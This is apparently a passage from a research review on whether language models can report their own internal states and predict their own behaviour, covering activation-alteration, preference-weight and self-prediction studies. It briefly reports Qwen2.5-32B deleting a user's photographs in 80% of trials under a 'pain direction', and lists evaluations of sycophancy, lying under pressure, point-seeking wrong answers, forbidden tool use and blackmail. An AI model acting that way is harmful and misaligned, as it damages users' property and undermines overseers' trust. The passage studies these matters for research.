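A report should also give a listener more information than the visible text does. Ferrara planned to compare each model with the best of three outside readers: a fresh copy of the same model, a stronger model, and a classifier trained on the outputs. He used only the fresh copy. In the main tests, the question about the alteration came first, so the copy had no altered answer to read. This control was therefore much weaker than planned.

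These gaps would matter more if a model had seemed to detect the alteration, but no model did convincingly better than chance, even against the sham runs.

### Sixteen extra yes answers

The main result is that the models' answers had an AUROC of 0.5007 (0.5 is guessing) across 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs. This equals a Peirce skill score of 0.0014, or only about 16 more yes answers on the altered runs than on the sham runs.

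All these pairs come from two models, 7,570 from Qwen and 3,646 from Mistral. The test of all eight models has only 508 pairs, and its pooled result is also at chance. Qwen2.5-0.5B contributed only 10 of those pairs because it rarely produced a usable report, and a DeepSeek reasoning model contributed only 12 because it usually ran out of space before finishing its reasoning. In a separate set of 19,520 measurements on three models, Ferrara altered other components at layers from 8 to 31 and still found no sign of detection. When he asked those models where the change was, they declined to name a layer about four times out of five.

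The random patterns had a surprising effect. These are the shares of usable reports that claimed a change:

| Model | Real alteration | Nothing altered | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 90% | 100% |
| GLM-4-9B | 7% | 5% | 38% |
| Phi-4 | 30% | 32% | 58% |

(The 32% for Phi-4 follows from its AUROC.) Ferrara takes the last column as a sign that the reports respond to disturbance rather than to the particular thing he altered. But if the task had been to detect the random patterns, GLM-4-9B would have had a Peirce score of about 0.33. That score could come from a general push toward "yes", which only control questions on other subjects could rule out. Still, these figures make it hard to conclude from the null result that the models' reports are insensitive to every change in their activations.

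### Turning "no effect found" into a bound

Failing to find an effect in a small sample is weak evidence that there is none. If a model is right on 20 trials out of 40, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. With very large samples, an ordinary significance test will detect effects too small to matter. Ferrara's 95% interval for d-prime, 0.0017 to 0.0062, excludes zero, so a careless reader could mistake this tiny effect for a meaningful ability to detect alterations.

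An equivalence test asks whether the effect is smaller than some margin. The tester tries to reject two hypotheses, that AUROC is above 0.5 by at least the margin and that it is below 0.5 by at least the margin. If the data reject both, the true value lies between those limits. Ferrara didn't choose a margin in advance but calculated the smallest one that would pass. For a positive estimate and a 5% significance level, this is

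smallest margin = estimated advantage + 1.645 × standard error

The estimated advantage is 0.07 percentage points of AUROC. His published *p*-values imply a standard error of about 0.021 points, so the smallest margin is about 0.105 points. At a much stricter significance level (*p* < 0.0001), he puts the advantage below 0.15 points, which is too small to be useful for monitoring.

The bound is tight partly because the answers hardly varied. Two thirds of the pairs come from Qwen, which almost always answered no, and a pair with two identical answers adds no uncertainty to the estimate. The bound covers only two models and one kind of question. Across all eight models, the interval for d-prime is nearly 20 times as wide.

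The bound also leaves out uncertainty about how to score missing answers. Ferrara dropped any pair in which either report was unusable, and Mistral gave usable reports less often after an alteration than in the sham runs. When Ferrara counted unusable reports as showing no detection, d-prime fell from 0.0039 to −0.122. This corresponds to an AUROC roughly two percentage points below chance, far outside the 0.15-point bound. The negative value is probably an artefact of the missing answers rather than a reversed signal. Neither scoring method suggests that the models detected anything, but the precision of the headline figure depends on which one is used.

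### Was there anything to report?

A null result could also mean that the alteration left no trace or that the scoring would have missed a good report, so Ferrara checked both possibilities.

To look for a trace, he trained two linear probes, one for Qwen and one for Mistral, to classify runs as altered or sham from a weighted sum of activations. Each probe learned from 144 sets of activations and was tested on another 48. The probes classified 95.8% of the test sets correctly for Qwen and 75.0% for Mistral, compared with 50% for guessing. When he shuffled the labels and retrained each probe 200 times, none of the retrained probes did as well. New probes at layers 20 and 24, which are closer to the output, made no errors in either model.

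To test the scoring, he fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 400 altered and 400 sham runs. In the altered runs, he replaced the activations at the first three positions in the text with a random pattern. The fine-tuned model made no mistakes on 100 new patterns and 100 sham runs. Its d-prime was 5.15, the value that his correction for rates of zero and one gives any perfect score on 100 trials of each kind.

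Together, these checks show that the information was in the activations and that a model could learn to report such a change. They don't fully support Ferrara's conclusion that the failure lies "in the path from internal state to verbal report". The probe was trained on labelled examples of the alteration and the original models were not, so the probe may detect a pattern that the rest of the network doesn't use. Fine-tuning may also have created a new connection between activations and verbal reports instead of enabling one that already existed.

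### Qwen's confidence

Qwen2.5-7B was the exception to the null result. It answered "no change" in all 94 altered runs and all 96 sham runs that produced a usable report, but its average confidence in that answer was 62% in the altered runs and 86% in the sham runs. Its confidence separated the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 0.647.

This is possible because a yes-or-no answer shows only whether the evidence passed the threshold for saying yes, while stated confidence can also reflect how the evidence varies below it. Suppose, for simplicity, that Qwen only ever said it was 95% or 15% sure. These invented counts come close to its real averages and AUROC:

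| Report | 100 altered runs | 100 sham runs |
|---|---|---|
| "No change", 95% sure | 59 | 88 |
| "No change", 15% sure | 41 | 12 |

Of the 53 low-confidence reports, 41 (77%) come from altered runs, compared with 59 of the 147 high-confidence reports (40%). The confidence level therefore gives some information about whether a run was altered, even if the reader ignores the words "no change". But if only one run in 1,000 were altered, a low-confidence report would raise the chance of an alteration from 0.1% to just 0.3%.

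In all 94 altered runs, Qwen still wrongly said that nothing had changed, with an average confidence of 62%. Across all 190 runs, its average confidence was 74%, but it was right only half the time. In the simplified table, "no change, 95% sure" means a 5% probability of an alteration, and "no change, 15% sure" means an 85% probability. Those probabilities have a Brier score of 0.32, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

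Recalibration could correct the confidence numbers, but they still wouldn't show what had changed. The alteration might also lower Qwen's confidence in everything it says, in which case the numbers wouldn't be about the change at all. A tester could check this by asking the altered model how confident it is in an unrelated fact.

Ferrara's project page, *OWMI* (2026), explains that Qwen's 0.647 measures only how well its confidence separated altered from sham runs, and doesn't show that Qwen had insight into whether its reports were right. Qwen always said "no change", so it was right exactly when nothing had changed. The estimate was the highest of eight, but its 95% interval, 0.57 to 0.72, is far enough from chance (0.5) that luck in picking the highest is an unlikely explanation. This result doesn't justify assuming that other models' confidence works the same way. GLM-4-9B had the next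 strongest result, 0.571, with an interval that almost reached chance.

### A follow-up with a pain direction

In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), Ferrara carried out the comparisons that were incomplete in August. He added a "pain direction", an activation pattern that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found to separate descriptions of pain from descriptions of sadness, fear and other states. Representing pain doesn't show that a model feels it. Ferrara also matched the random patterns' effect on output to within 3%, and had each model read its own altered answer without the pattern in its activations.

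Llama 3.1 8B and two versions of Qwen2.5-7B did not name the pain in 35 of 36 combinations of model, wording and strength. In the other, Llama named pain in four of 120 trials, and in three of the same 120 from its altered text alone. Qwen2.5-32B said that nothing had changed in all 17,640 of its reports, yet the pain direction strongly affected what it did. When offered one button that deleted a user's photographs and another that turned on a desk lamp, it chose to delete the photographs in 80% of trials with the pain direction, 29% with a sadness direction and none without either.

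Probes could distinguish pain from sadness at least 98% of the time, and fine-tuned models again perfectly reported the states they had been trained to report. But after Ferrara trained Qwen2.5-7B to report six kinds of pattern, including pain, the model correctly named five new ones at most 6% of the time and called sadness "pain" in every trial. This supports the suspicion that fine-tuning teaches a model labels for particular patterns instead of unlocking a general ability to describe its state.

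The follow-up also showed a weakness in the text-only control. At the highest strength, models that read their own altered answers and had to report on themselves named pain in only five of 1,800 trials. When Ferrara presented the same answers to an unaltered model as someone else's writing, it recognised pain in 15% to 79% of them, depending on which model had written them. The answers contained plenty of evidence of pain, but models rarely reported it when asked about their own state. The control should therefore have an outside reader judge the text rather than report on itself. Otherwise the control is too weak, and a model could pass it using information that anyone could have read in its answer.

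### Why other studies find detection

Other experiments have produced much better reports than Ferrara's:

| Study | Model | Alteration | "Yes" when altered | "Yes" when not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | Concept, one layer | 20%, and named it | 0% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Concept, removed before the question | 40% | 1% |
| Ferrara, August | Qwen2.5-7B | No nameable content, one layer | 0% | 0% |
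| Ferrara, November | Qwen2.5-32B | Pain direction, one layer | 0% | 0% |

Model size is the obvious explanation, since Claude Opus 4.1 is probably far larger than any of Ferrara's models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* provides some evidence for this. It asked Llama models which of five sentences contained an injection. At their best settings, the 1-billion-parameter model did no better than the 20% expected from guessing, the 3-billion-parameter model was right about 65% of the time, and the 8-billion-parameter model about 88%.

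But size can't be the whole explanation. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They disturbed the activations for one sentence by adding random noise or by zeroing random entries (dropout), and asked whether anyone had applied a perturbation. When the activations were undisturbed, no model said yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the strongest noise level, most said yes at least 95.9% of the time, which gives a Peirce score of at least 0.83. The models rarely said yes to questions such as whether an English sentence was in French, so the noise didn't simply push them toward that answer.

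The type of alteration probably matters more. Ferrara changed one place at a time, while Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed every layer. Fornasiere and colleagues also calibrated the range of strengths for each model, from the level where it began to identify the disturbed sentence to the level where it started failing easy questions about the text. Their alterations may therefore have been much easier to notice. The high rate of yes answers after random patterns in GLM-4-9B and Phi-4 also suggests that only some alterations affect a model's reports.

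How the question is asked also affects the answer. OLMo 3.1 32B could almost always tell which of two sentences Fornasiere and colleagues had disturbed, but it rarely said yes when shown one sentence and asked whether they had disturbed it. They found that preference training had made the model more likely to say no to any unclear question, without making it less sensitive to the disturbance. Some of the models' failures to report a change in Ferrara's August study could have the same cause. This is a less likely explanation for their failure to report pain, because Ferrara also made the smaller models choose between pain and another state, with no option to answer "nothing", and the pattern never moved their choices toward pain. A prompt modelled on the concept-injection studies did not help either.

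The location and timing of the alteration are weaker explanations for the difference between Lindsey's and Ferrara's results. Lindsey's best results came from altering the network about two thirds of the way through, while Ferrara's main tests altered layer 16, which is about halfway through Mistral and a third of the way through the DeepSeek model. However, moving the alteration made little difference in Ferrara's wider set of tests. When Ferrara kept the pain direction in place while the model answered, as Lindsey had with concepts, models still named pain in at most 1.9% of reports at a moderate strength. At the highest strength, Llama named it 38% of the time, but it did so just as often when judging a neutral passage by someone else.

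Because these studies differ in several ways, comparing their results can't show which difference matters. Both Ferrara and Fornasiere and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, so a researcher could use that model to test each study's alterations with each study's questions. If the model gave good reports of noise under both sets of questions but of Ferrara's alterations under neither, the type of alteration would be responsible. If the results for the same alteration changed with the wording of the questions, the wording would be responsible. Repeating the experiment on larger models from the same family would test the effect of size.

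Ferrara proposes a way to find where a report fails. A researcher would measure how the alteration changes the activations at the point where the model begins its report, then copy that difference into otherwise unaltered runs of the original model and of a model fine-tuned to report. If only the fine-tuned model reported the state, the information needed for a report would be present at that point, but the original model would be unable to put it into words. If neither did, the copied difference would lack something the fine-tuned model needs, and the researcher would have to look earlier in the computation.

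## Reports of the weights behind a model's choices

Ferrara's alterations played no part in the model's ordinary work. A tester can instead train a model to make decisions in a particular way and then ask it how it decides. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. The models reported numbers on a scale, which have to be scored differently from yes-or-no answers or probabilities.

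### Teaching a model Macbeth's taste in flats

The researchers invented 100 named characters, each of whom chooses between two options of a particular kind. Macbeth chooses between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differ in five attributes, such as a flat's floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew a hidden weight for each attribute at random between −100 and 100. A weight of 80 on ceiling height means a strong preference for high ceilings, and −80 means an equally strong preference for low ones. An option's score is the sum of its attributes, each put on a common scale and multiplied by its weight. The character picks the option with the higher score.

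Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 50 choices by each character. These 5,000 examples showed the options and the choice but not the weights. Each model then made 50 new choices for each character. In separate conversations, where it couldn't see those choices, it reported how heavily it weighted each attribute on a scale from −100 to 100. The researchers averaged ten reports.

The hidden weights can't serve as the ground truth, because a model may not have learned them exactly. The researchers therefore estimated the weights that each model was really using from its 50 new choices, with a logistic regression:

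log odds of choosing A = constant + *w*₁*d*₁ + … + *w*₅*d*₅

Each *d* is the difference between the two options on one attribute, as a fraction of that attribute's range. The regression finds the weights *w* that best fit the model's choices. If the model keeps choosing the flat with higher ceilings even when that flat is worse in other ways, the estimated weight for ceilings is large. The estimated weights correlated with the hidden weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had learned the preferences well.

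These are the correlations between the reported weights and the estimated ones:

| Reports from | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| The model fine-tuned on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same model after training in self-description | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues gave the models the correct weights for half of the characters as examples of good reports. They tested the models on the other half, then swapped the halves.

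The training also helped with preferences that nobody had instilled. For 100 new characters, the models had to rely on their own ideas of what each would like, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. The training raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of in a comparable study of people is about 0.80. But the models were still reporting five weights behind a choice between two options, and the researchers didn't test whether the training helps with any other kind of self-report.

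Fifty choices can't determine five weights exactly, so even a perfect report would have a correlation below 1 with the estimated weights. GPT-4o's estimated weights have a correlation of 0.84 with the hidden weights. If the estimation errors are random, their correlation with the weights GPT-4o really uses must be at least that high. Correcting for the errors would therefore raise the correlation of 0.54 to at most 0.64 (0.54/0.84) and the correlation of 0.74 to at most 0.88.

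### Correlation and agreement

Doubling every reported weight, or adding 30 to each, leaves the correlation unchanged. A high correlation therefore shows that reports are informative, but not that they are accurate.

In 1988 Murphy showed how to split the squared error of such reports into components, much as his better-known decomposition does for probabilities. The baseline is to state the average true weight every time, which gives a mean squared error equal to the variance of the true weights. Skill is the fraction by which the reports' mean squared error is lower than the baseline's. It is 1 for perfect reports, 0 for reports as accurate as the baseline, and negative for worse ones.

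Let *r* be the correlation, *k* the standard deviation of the reports divided by that of the truth, and *b* the mean bias (average report minus average truth) divided by the standard deviation of the truth. If the variance of the truth counts as 1, the reports' mean squared error is

1 + *k*² − 2*rk* + *b*²

Subtracting this from 1 gives a skill of 2*rk* − *k*² − *b*². Since 2*rk* − *k*² equals *r*² − (*r* − *k*)², that is the same as

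skill = *r*² − (*r* − *k*)² − *b*²

The documentation of climpred, a software package for checking climate forecasts, gives the formula in this form. The first term measures informativeness, but only the part a straight line can capture. The other two terms penalize reports with the wrong spread or the wrong average.

If a model's reports have a correlation of 0.7 with the true weights and no mean bias, but twice the standard deviation, their skill is 0.49 − (0.7 − 2)², or −1.20. Their squared error is 2.2 times that of stating the average true weight every time. Shrinking each report's distance from the average to 35% of its original size reduces the standard deviation to 0.7 times that of the true weights. This makes the second term zero and raises the skill to 0.49.

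| Spread of reports ÷ spread of truth | Skill when the correlation is 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 1.4 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.20 |

An imperfect report has a lower squared error if it stays closer to the average, so the best spread is smaller than the spread of the true values. Mayer and Yang (2024), in *Potential root mean square error skill score*, recommend a related score for solar power forecasts that depends on correlation instead of the forecasts' errors. They call it "potential" skill because it shows how accurate the forecasts could be after a linear correction, and they warn that badly biased forecasts can score well on it.

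When the reports and the truth have equal spreads and averages, the skill is 2*r* − 1, so the reports have skill only if the correlation exceeds 0.5. The WMO's *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)*, a manual for seasonal weather forecasting, includes a note to this effect. GPT-4o-mini's correlation before training in self-description was exactly 0.50. If its reports had the right spread and average, someone who took them at face value would have done no better than by assuming the average weight every time. Under the same assumption, GPT-4o's skill would have been 0.08. After training, the skill would be 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.48 for GPT-4o. With the best possible rescaling, the skill before training would have been 0.25 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.29 for GPT-4o.

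### What the published data could still show

Plunkett and colleagues report only one of the three terms, the correlation. They standardised all the weights before comparing them, which removes the other two terms by giving the reported and true weights the same average and spread. Their data are public, so anyone could compute the missing terms, but they would first have to choose a scale, because choices show only how the weights compare with each other. Someone who weights light at 40 and noise at −20 makes the same choices as someone who weights them at 80 and −40. The weights from a logistic regression don't provide this scale either, because they grow when a model chooses more consistently, even if its priorities stay the same.

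Reports that exaggerate all of a model's weights by the same factor still predict its choices, but reports that are all too high by the same amount can mispredict them. Suppose the true weights are 40 for light and −40 for noise. Reports of 80 and −80 predict the same choices. Reports of 100 and 20, which are both 60 too high, wrongly imply that noise makes the model more likely to choose an option. Correlation ignores both errors, but the mean bias is the more useful of the two missing terms because it detects the one that affects predictions.

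Computing the bias would also help check for a possible misunderstanding of the prompt, which asks "how heavily" the model weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100, without explaining what a negative number means. A model that prefers quiet flats could reasonably answer 80 for noise, to mean that noise matters a lot. If a model knew all its weights exactly but reported half of the negative ones as positive, the correlation would be about 0.55, close to what GPT-4o scored before training in self-description. The training might then have mainly taught the models what a minus sign means, which would improve their reports for new characters too. This could be tested by counting how often the reported and estimated weights had opposite signs before and after the training.

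A change in one term can also be due to chance. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, provide significance tests for a similar split, based on linear recalibration. They applied the tests to professionals' and consumers' forecasts of US inflation. The two groups' overall scores usually didn't differ significantly, and the groups were about equally well calibrated, but the professionals were significantly better at telling high inflation from low.

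### Could the models have guessed their weights?

Most people prefer quiet flats with plenty of space. A model could know this, choose accordingly and report matching weights without knowing anything about how it chooses. To prevent this, Plunkett and colleagues drew the hidden weights at random, so Macbeth was as likely to want a small flat as a large one. The models could still have kept some of their original preferences after fine-tuning, so they also asked the original models for their weights. Those reports had almost no relation to the fine-tuned models' choices (first row of the table of correlations). Knowledge of what people usually prefer therefore can't explain the correlations of 0.54 and 0.50.

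The results for the 100 new characters don't have this protection, because the models' weights came from their own ideas of what each character would want. Another model with similar ideas might have predicted those weights just as well. A good control would check whether GPT-4o-mini's reports match GPT-4o's choices as closely as GPT-4o's own reports do.

Singh and colleagues consider the controls in the main experiment strong, but point out that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge instead of monitoring as the model decides. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) describes this problem in general terms, and it applies to Plunkett's own experiment. Training on Macbeth's choices might make a model choose low ceilings for Macbeth and, separately, make it say that low ceilings matter to him. The report would then be correct but not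 grounded in Lindsey's sense. Morris and Plunkett expect such reports to be less reliable in situations for which training has stored no description.

It is also unclear how far these reports describe the model itself. In every example, the model chooses on behalf of a character, such as Macbeth, so it may have learned facts about the character as a reader would.

### A replication in open models

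Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All five learned to choose by the hidden weights, with correlations of about 0.9, but only the largest began to report those weights. After training, the reports of the 4 and 8 billion parameter models correlated negatively with their choices, which Atkinson and colleagues can't fully explain. Before any fine-tuning, all the models except the smallest had given reports that matched their choices better than chance, probably because common sense shaped both.

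With better training settings, the largest model learned to choose well long before it could report the weights behind its choices, and its training never included an example of such a report.

| Qwen3-32B | Correlation of choices with hidden weights | Correlation of reports with choices |
|---|---|---|
| After 1,000 training steps | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| After 3,000 training steps | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The 0.83 correlation is higher than any in the original study, but the two studies' figures aren't directly comparable. Atkinson and colleagues computed a correlation for each character's five weights and averaged the results, while the original study pooled all characters' weights. They also picked their training settings from 15 random combinations, partly because those settings produced good reports. In a similar search with Google's Gemma 4, some runs of the 31-billion-parameter model reached at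 least 0.8. In every other run where a model had learned to choose well, the correlation was 0.3 or lower, so a model can learn preferences thoroughly without becoming able to report them.

Atkinson and colleagues also looked for signs of grounding by comparing the 32-billion-parameter model early in training, when it reported badly, with the same model late in training, when it reported well. For each of 32 new characters, they added a small set of new parameters to both versions and trained these parameters only on that character's choices. They then estimated how much each part of the addition contributed to choices and to reports. The average similarity between the two sets of contributions was 0.34 in the late version and 0.08 in the early one, where 1 means identical patterns. Choices and reports therefore relied more on the same parameters in the version that reported well, which makes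 it less likely that training affected choices and reports entirely separately.

However, all the good reporters came from the later stage, so longer training might have increased the overlap for some other reason. Within the early model alone, the characters whose weights it reported better tended to have more overlap, but the correlation was only 0.20 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.38).

### The reasons that ordinary models give

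Users usually ask for reasons from models that nobody has trained to have particular preferences. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) compares how often models mention an attribute when explaining their choice of hotel with how much that attribute influences their choices. The rank correlations were between 0.59 and 0.85, so the explanations were informative about which attributes mattered more. But one model mentioned brand in up to 55% of its reasons, and brand accounted for only 2.0% of the total influence on choices. A hotel's position in the list accounted for 4.1%, but models mentioned it in at most 0.7% of their reasons. The two kinds of percentage aren't on the same scale, since one reason can mention several attributes, but a reader would still conclude from the reasons that brand mattered and list position didn't.

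In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two drugs, policies or software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. They asked the models only which attribute had mattered most, not for a full set of weights. As in the flat experiment, a logistic regression on earlier choices supplied the ground truth. Across four models, each with and without extended reasoning, the regression correctly predicted 80.4% of new choices. The models named the attribute with the most influence in the regression 61.0% of the time.

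The models' 61% is better than a sensible guesser would do, but not by much. Picking one of the four attributes at random would be right 25% of the time, but a sensible guesser would name only attributes on which the chosen option was better, and often there are just one or two. If the ratings were drawn evenly, such a guesser would be right about 60% of the time when the regression predicted the choice correctly, and therefore nearly half the time overall.

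Freedman and Toni also asked the same models, in a new conversation, to rate how decisive each attribute was. The models made no choice this time and weren't told which option they had chosen before. Their top-rated attribute matched the regression 61.3% of the time. The models were no more accurate when they explained a choice they had just made.

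## Predictions of a model's own behaviour

In the 1970s, psychologists tested people in a way similar to Freedman and Toni's, comparing a person's account of a judgement with a stranger's guess about it. This kind of comparison is now the main test of whether a model's description of its own behaviour contains self-specific information, meaning information that an outside observer or another model's report would not supply.

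### Subjects and observers in 1977

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested that it had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

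That shows people's reports can be wrong, but not where the reports come from. Nisbett and Wilson therefore described some of their experiments to people who hadn't taken part. In one, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and then had to name, for example, a detergent. The pairs doubled the share of target answers such as "Tide" from 10% to 20%, but the students gave other reasons for their answers, such as liking the box. Observers who read a description of the experiment guessed which pairs would influence which answers. Their guesses tended to agree with the students' reports, and both correlated slightly negatively with the real effects.

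Nisbett and Bellows made the comparison more systematically. Women read a job application from a would-be counsellor, rated her on four qualities, and then reported how much five details had influenced each rating. The details included her good looks, her excellent academic record and a cup of coffee she had spilled. Each detail appeared in only some of the applications, so the researchers could measure its true effect by comparing average ratings with and without it. Observers never saw an application and only answered questions such as how someone's good looks would affect how much they liked her.

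| Rating | Correlation of women's reports with true effects | Correlation of women's reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The observers' guesses about intelligence correlated at 0.98 with the true effects, so they were as good as the women's own reports. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on common beliefs about what influences such judgements, which happen to be right for intelligence. They proposed that a correct report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

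The evidence is weaker than the correlations suggest. Each correlation is based on only five details, so a value of 0.14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91. The researchers also averaged the reports across all the women, which removes any knowledge a woman had of how she differed from the others. Reports that only tie with the observers may or may not be informative. Those about intelligence were informative but redundant, while those about liking seem to have been no use at all.

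### Models trained to predict themselves

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) used other language models as the observers. They asked a model questions such as what the second character of its response would be if someone asked it to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". In a separate conversation, they gave it the list. If it answered "Togo", the correct prediction was "o". They asked about a property of the response because a model asked for the whole response could have just responded to the original prompt. The model had to predict without writing out any reasoning.

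Before fine-tuning, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always gave the most common answer to that type of question. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour from six sets of tasks, and tested it on six others. For comparison, they trained a different model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour.

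| Model to predict | Correct when predicting itself | Correct when the other model predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Llama predicted its own behaviour better than GPT-4o did, so GPT-4o's advantage in predicting itself can't be explained only by greater predictive ability. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after 10,000 examples, so extra training data didn't close the gap. The older GPT-3.5 predicted itself only 0.8 percentage points more accurately than other models predicted it.

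Self-trained models also gave better probabilities. If a model answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10% when asked for an animal, it should predict "a" as the second character 70% of the time. Binder and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and measured the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies. On lists of animals, the gap was 23.0 for Llama before training, 21.3 for another model trained to predict Llama, and 8.7 for Llama trained to predict itself. The training examples contained only the model's most likely answer, so Llama couldn't have copied the frequencies from them. The improvement was smaller for other properties of Llama's responses.

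In a further experiment, the researchers changed the self-trained GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without training it on any new predictions. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised a description of itself would have kept predicting its old behaviour.

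Binder and colleagues suspect that the model works out internally how it would respond, then identifies the property it was asked about. If so, self-prediction has little practical benefit, because asking a model how it would answer a prompt takes about as much computation as giving it the prompt. Self-prediction would save more computation on long tasks, but the models failed at those. For example, they couldn't predict the name of the main character in a story they would write.

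### Comparing a model with its near twins

Llama and GPT-4o are very different models, which may be why they predict each other badly. A model nearly identical to Llama might predict Llama as well as Llama predicts itself. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested this possibility with 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

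The researchers showed each model pairs of sentences that differed in one feature, which made one grammatical and the other ungrammatical. The ground truth was how much more probability the model assigned to one sentence than to the other, which they could read directly from its output. The self-report was the model's answer to questions such as which sentence was better English. They compared each model's answers with its own probabilities and with those of every other model.

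The answers were only weakly informative about the probabilities. Even within one model, the correlation never exceeded 0.25. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a twin, a version with different later training, or another model in its family. The correlation with unrelated models was only 0.03 lower. After the researchers controlled for how similar two models' probabilities were, a model had no advantage in predicting itself. The same was true when the researchers asked models which of two words better continued a text.

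These models had no training in self-prediction, so the result doesn't contradict Binder and colleagues' main finding. But it shows that their comparison needs a predicting model more similar to Llama, such as a near-identical model trained on Llama's behaviour. Their experiment that changed GPT-4o's behaviour partly answers this criticism, because the old and new versions are nearly identical and the predictions fitted the new version's behaviour better. However, only one model made predictions in that experiment, and these were compared with the behaviour of both versions.

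Song and colleagues, who found that models had no privileged access to their sampling temperature, also found that the models' reports of it followed the kind of sentence they had just written. The researchers asked four models for a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at temperatures from 0 to 2. Whatever the setting, the models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence. Neither these reports nor other models' guesses did better than chance. The reports were only as accurate as the guesses because they were uninformative, as the women's reports about liking seem to have been.

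### Nine evaluations and twelve model entries

People who want to know how a model will behave usually care more about its tendencies, such as how often it gives in to pressure, than about a single response. In September 2026, Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict such rates in nine evaluations. These covered knowledge, sycophancy, discrimination, lying under pressure, choosing wrong answers that earn more points, using forbidden tools, breaking an airline's rules, handing customers over to a human, and extreme scenarios involving blackmail or leaking secrets.

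Each evaluation is divided into conditions, which in the sycophancy test are the subjects in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. The model answers 20 questions on each subject, and the user then insists that a different option is right. The measured rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons. Blandfort and Pawar calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions, separately for each model and evaluation, and averaged the results. A model that predicts the same rate for every condition scores zero. Llama 3.3 70B scored zero in the sycophancy test because it predicted 0% for every subject.

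The twelve entries come from nine models. Six are small or medium-sized. The other three, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each appear twice, once with reasoning before answering and once without.

**Noise ceilings.** As with the human ratings of personality, noise in the measured rates limits how well anyone can predict them. If a model abandons six of 20 correct answers, the measured rate is 30%, with a standard error of about ten percentage points. Suppose the true rates also have a standard deviation of ten points across subjects. Half the variance in the measured rates is then noise, and even perfect predictions of the true rates would correlate with the measured rates at only about √0.5, or 0.71.

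Blandfort and Pawar estimated this ceiling for each combination of model and evaluation by simulating pairs of repeated measurements and taking the square root of the correlation between them. They kept 93 of the 108 combinations. They dropped six with ceilings below 0.71 and nine in which the model never showed the behaviour, so there was no pattern to predict. GPT-5.5, for instance, never used a forbidden tool in the final test.

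**Matched questions.** In the basic version, the model read a description of a condition and estimated how many times out of 100 it would take the action. In a matched version, it answered the same question about "capable AI agents in general". Blandfort and Pawar also repeated both versions with the exact test items. The model saw up to 20 items from each condition, one at a time, and predicted the outcome of each. They averaged these predictions to get its predicted rate. As a third comparison, they averaged the other models' predictions about themselves and used the result as a prediction for the model in question.

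| Source of the prediction | Correlation, description only | Correlation, exact items shown |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Seeing the items improved the predictions a great deal, but asking the model about itself didn't. Measurement noise can't explain the low correlations, because the typical self-prediction reached only 27% of its ceiling even with the items. The models also gave much the same predictions when asked again, so their answers weren't random.

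### Whose behaviour the predictions describe

With the items shown, the difference between the self-predictions and the generic ones was −0.03 (95% interval −0.10 to 0.03), so asking about the model itself is unlikely to help much.

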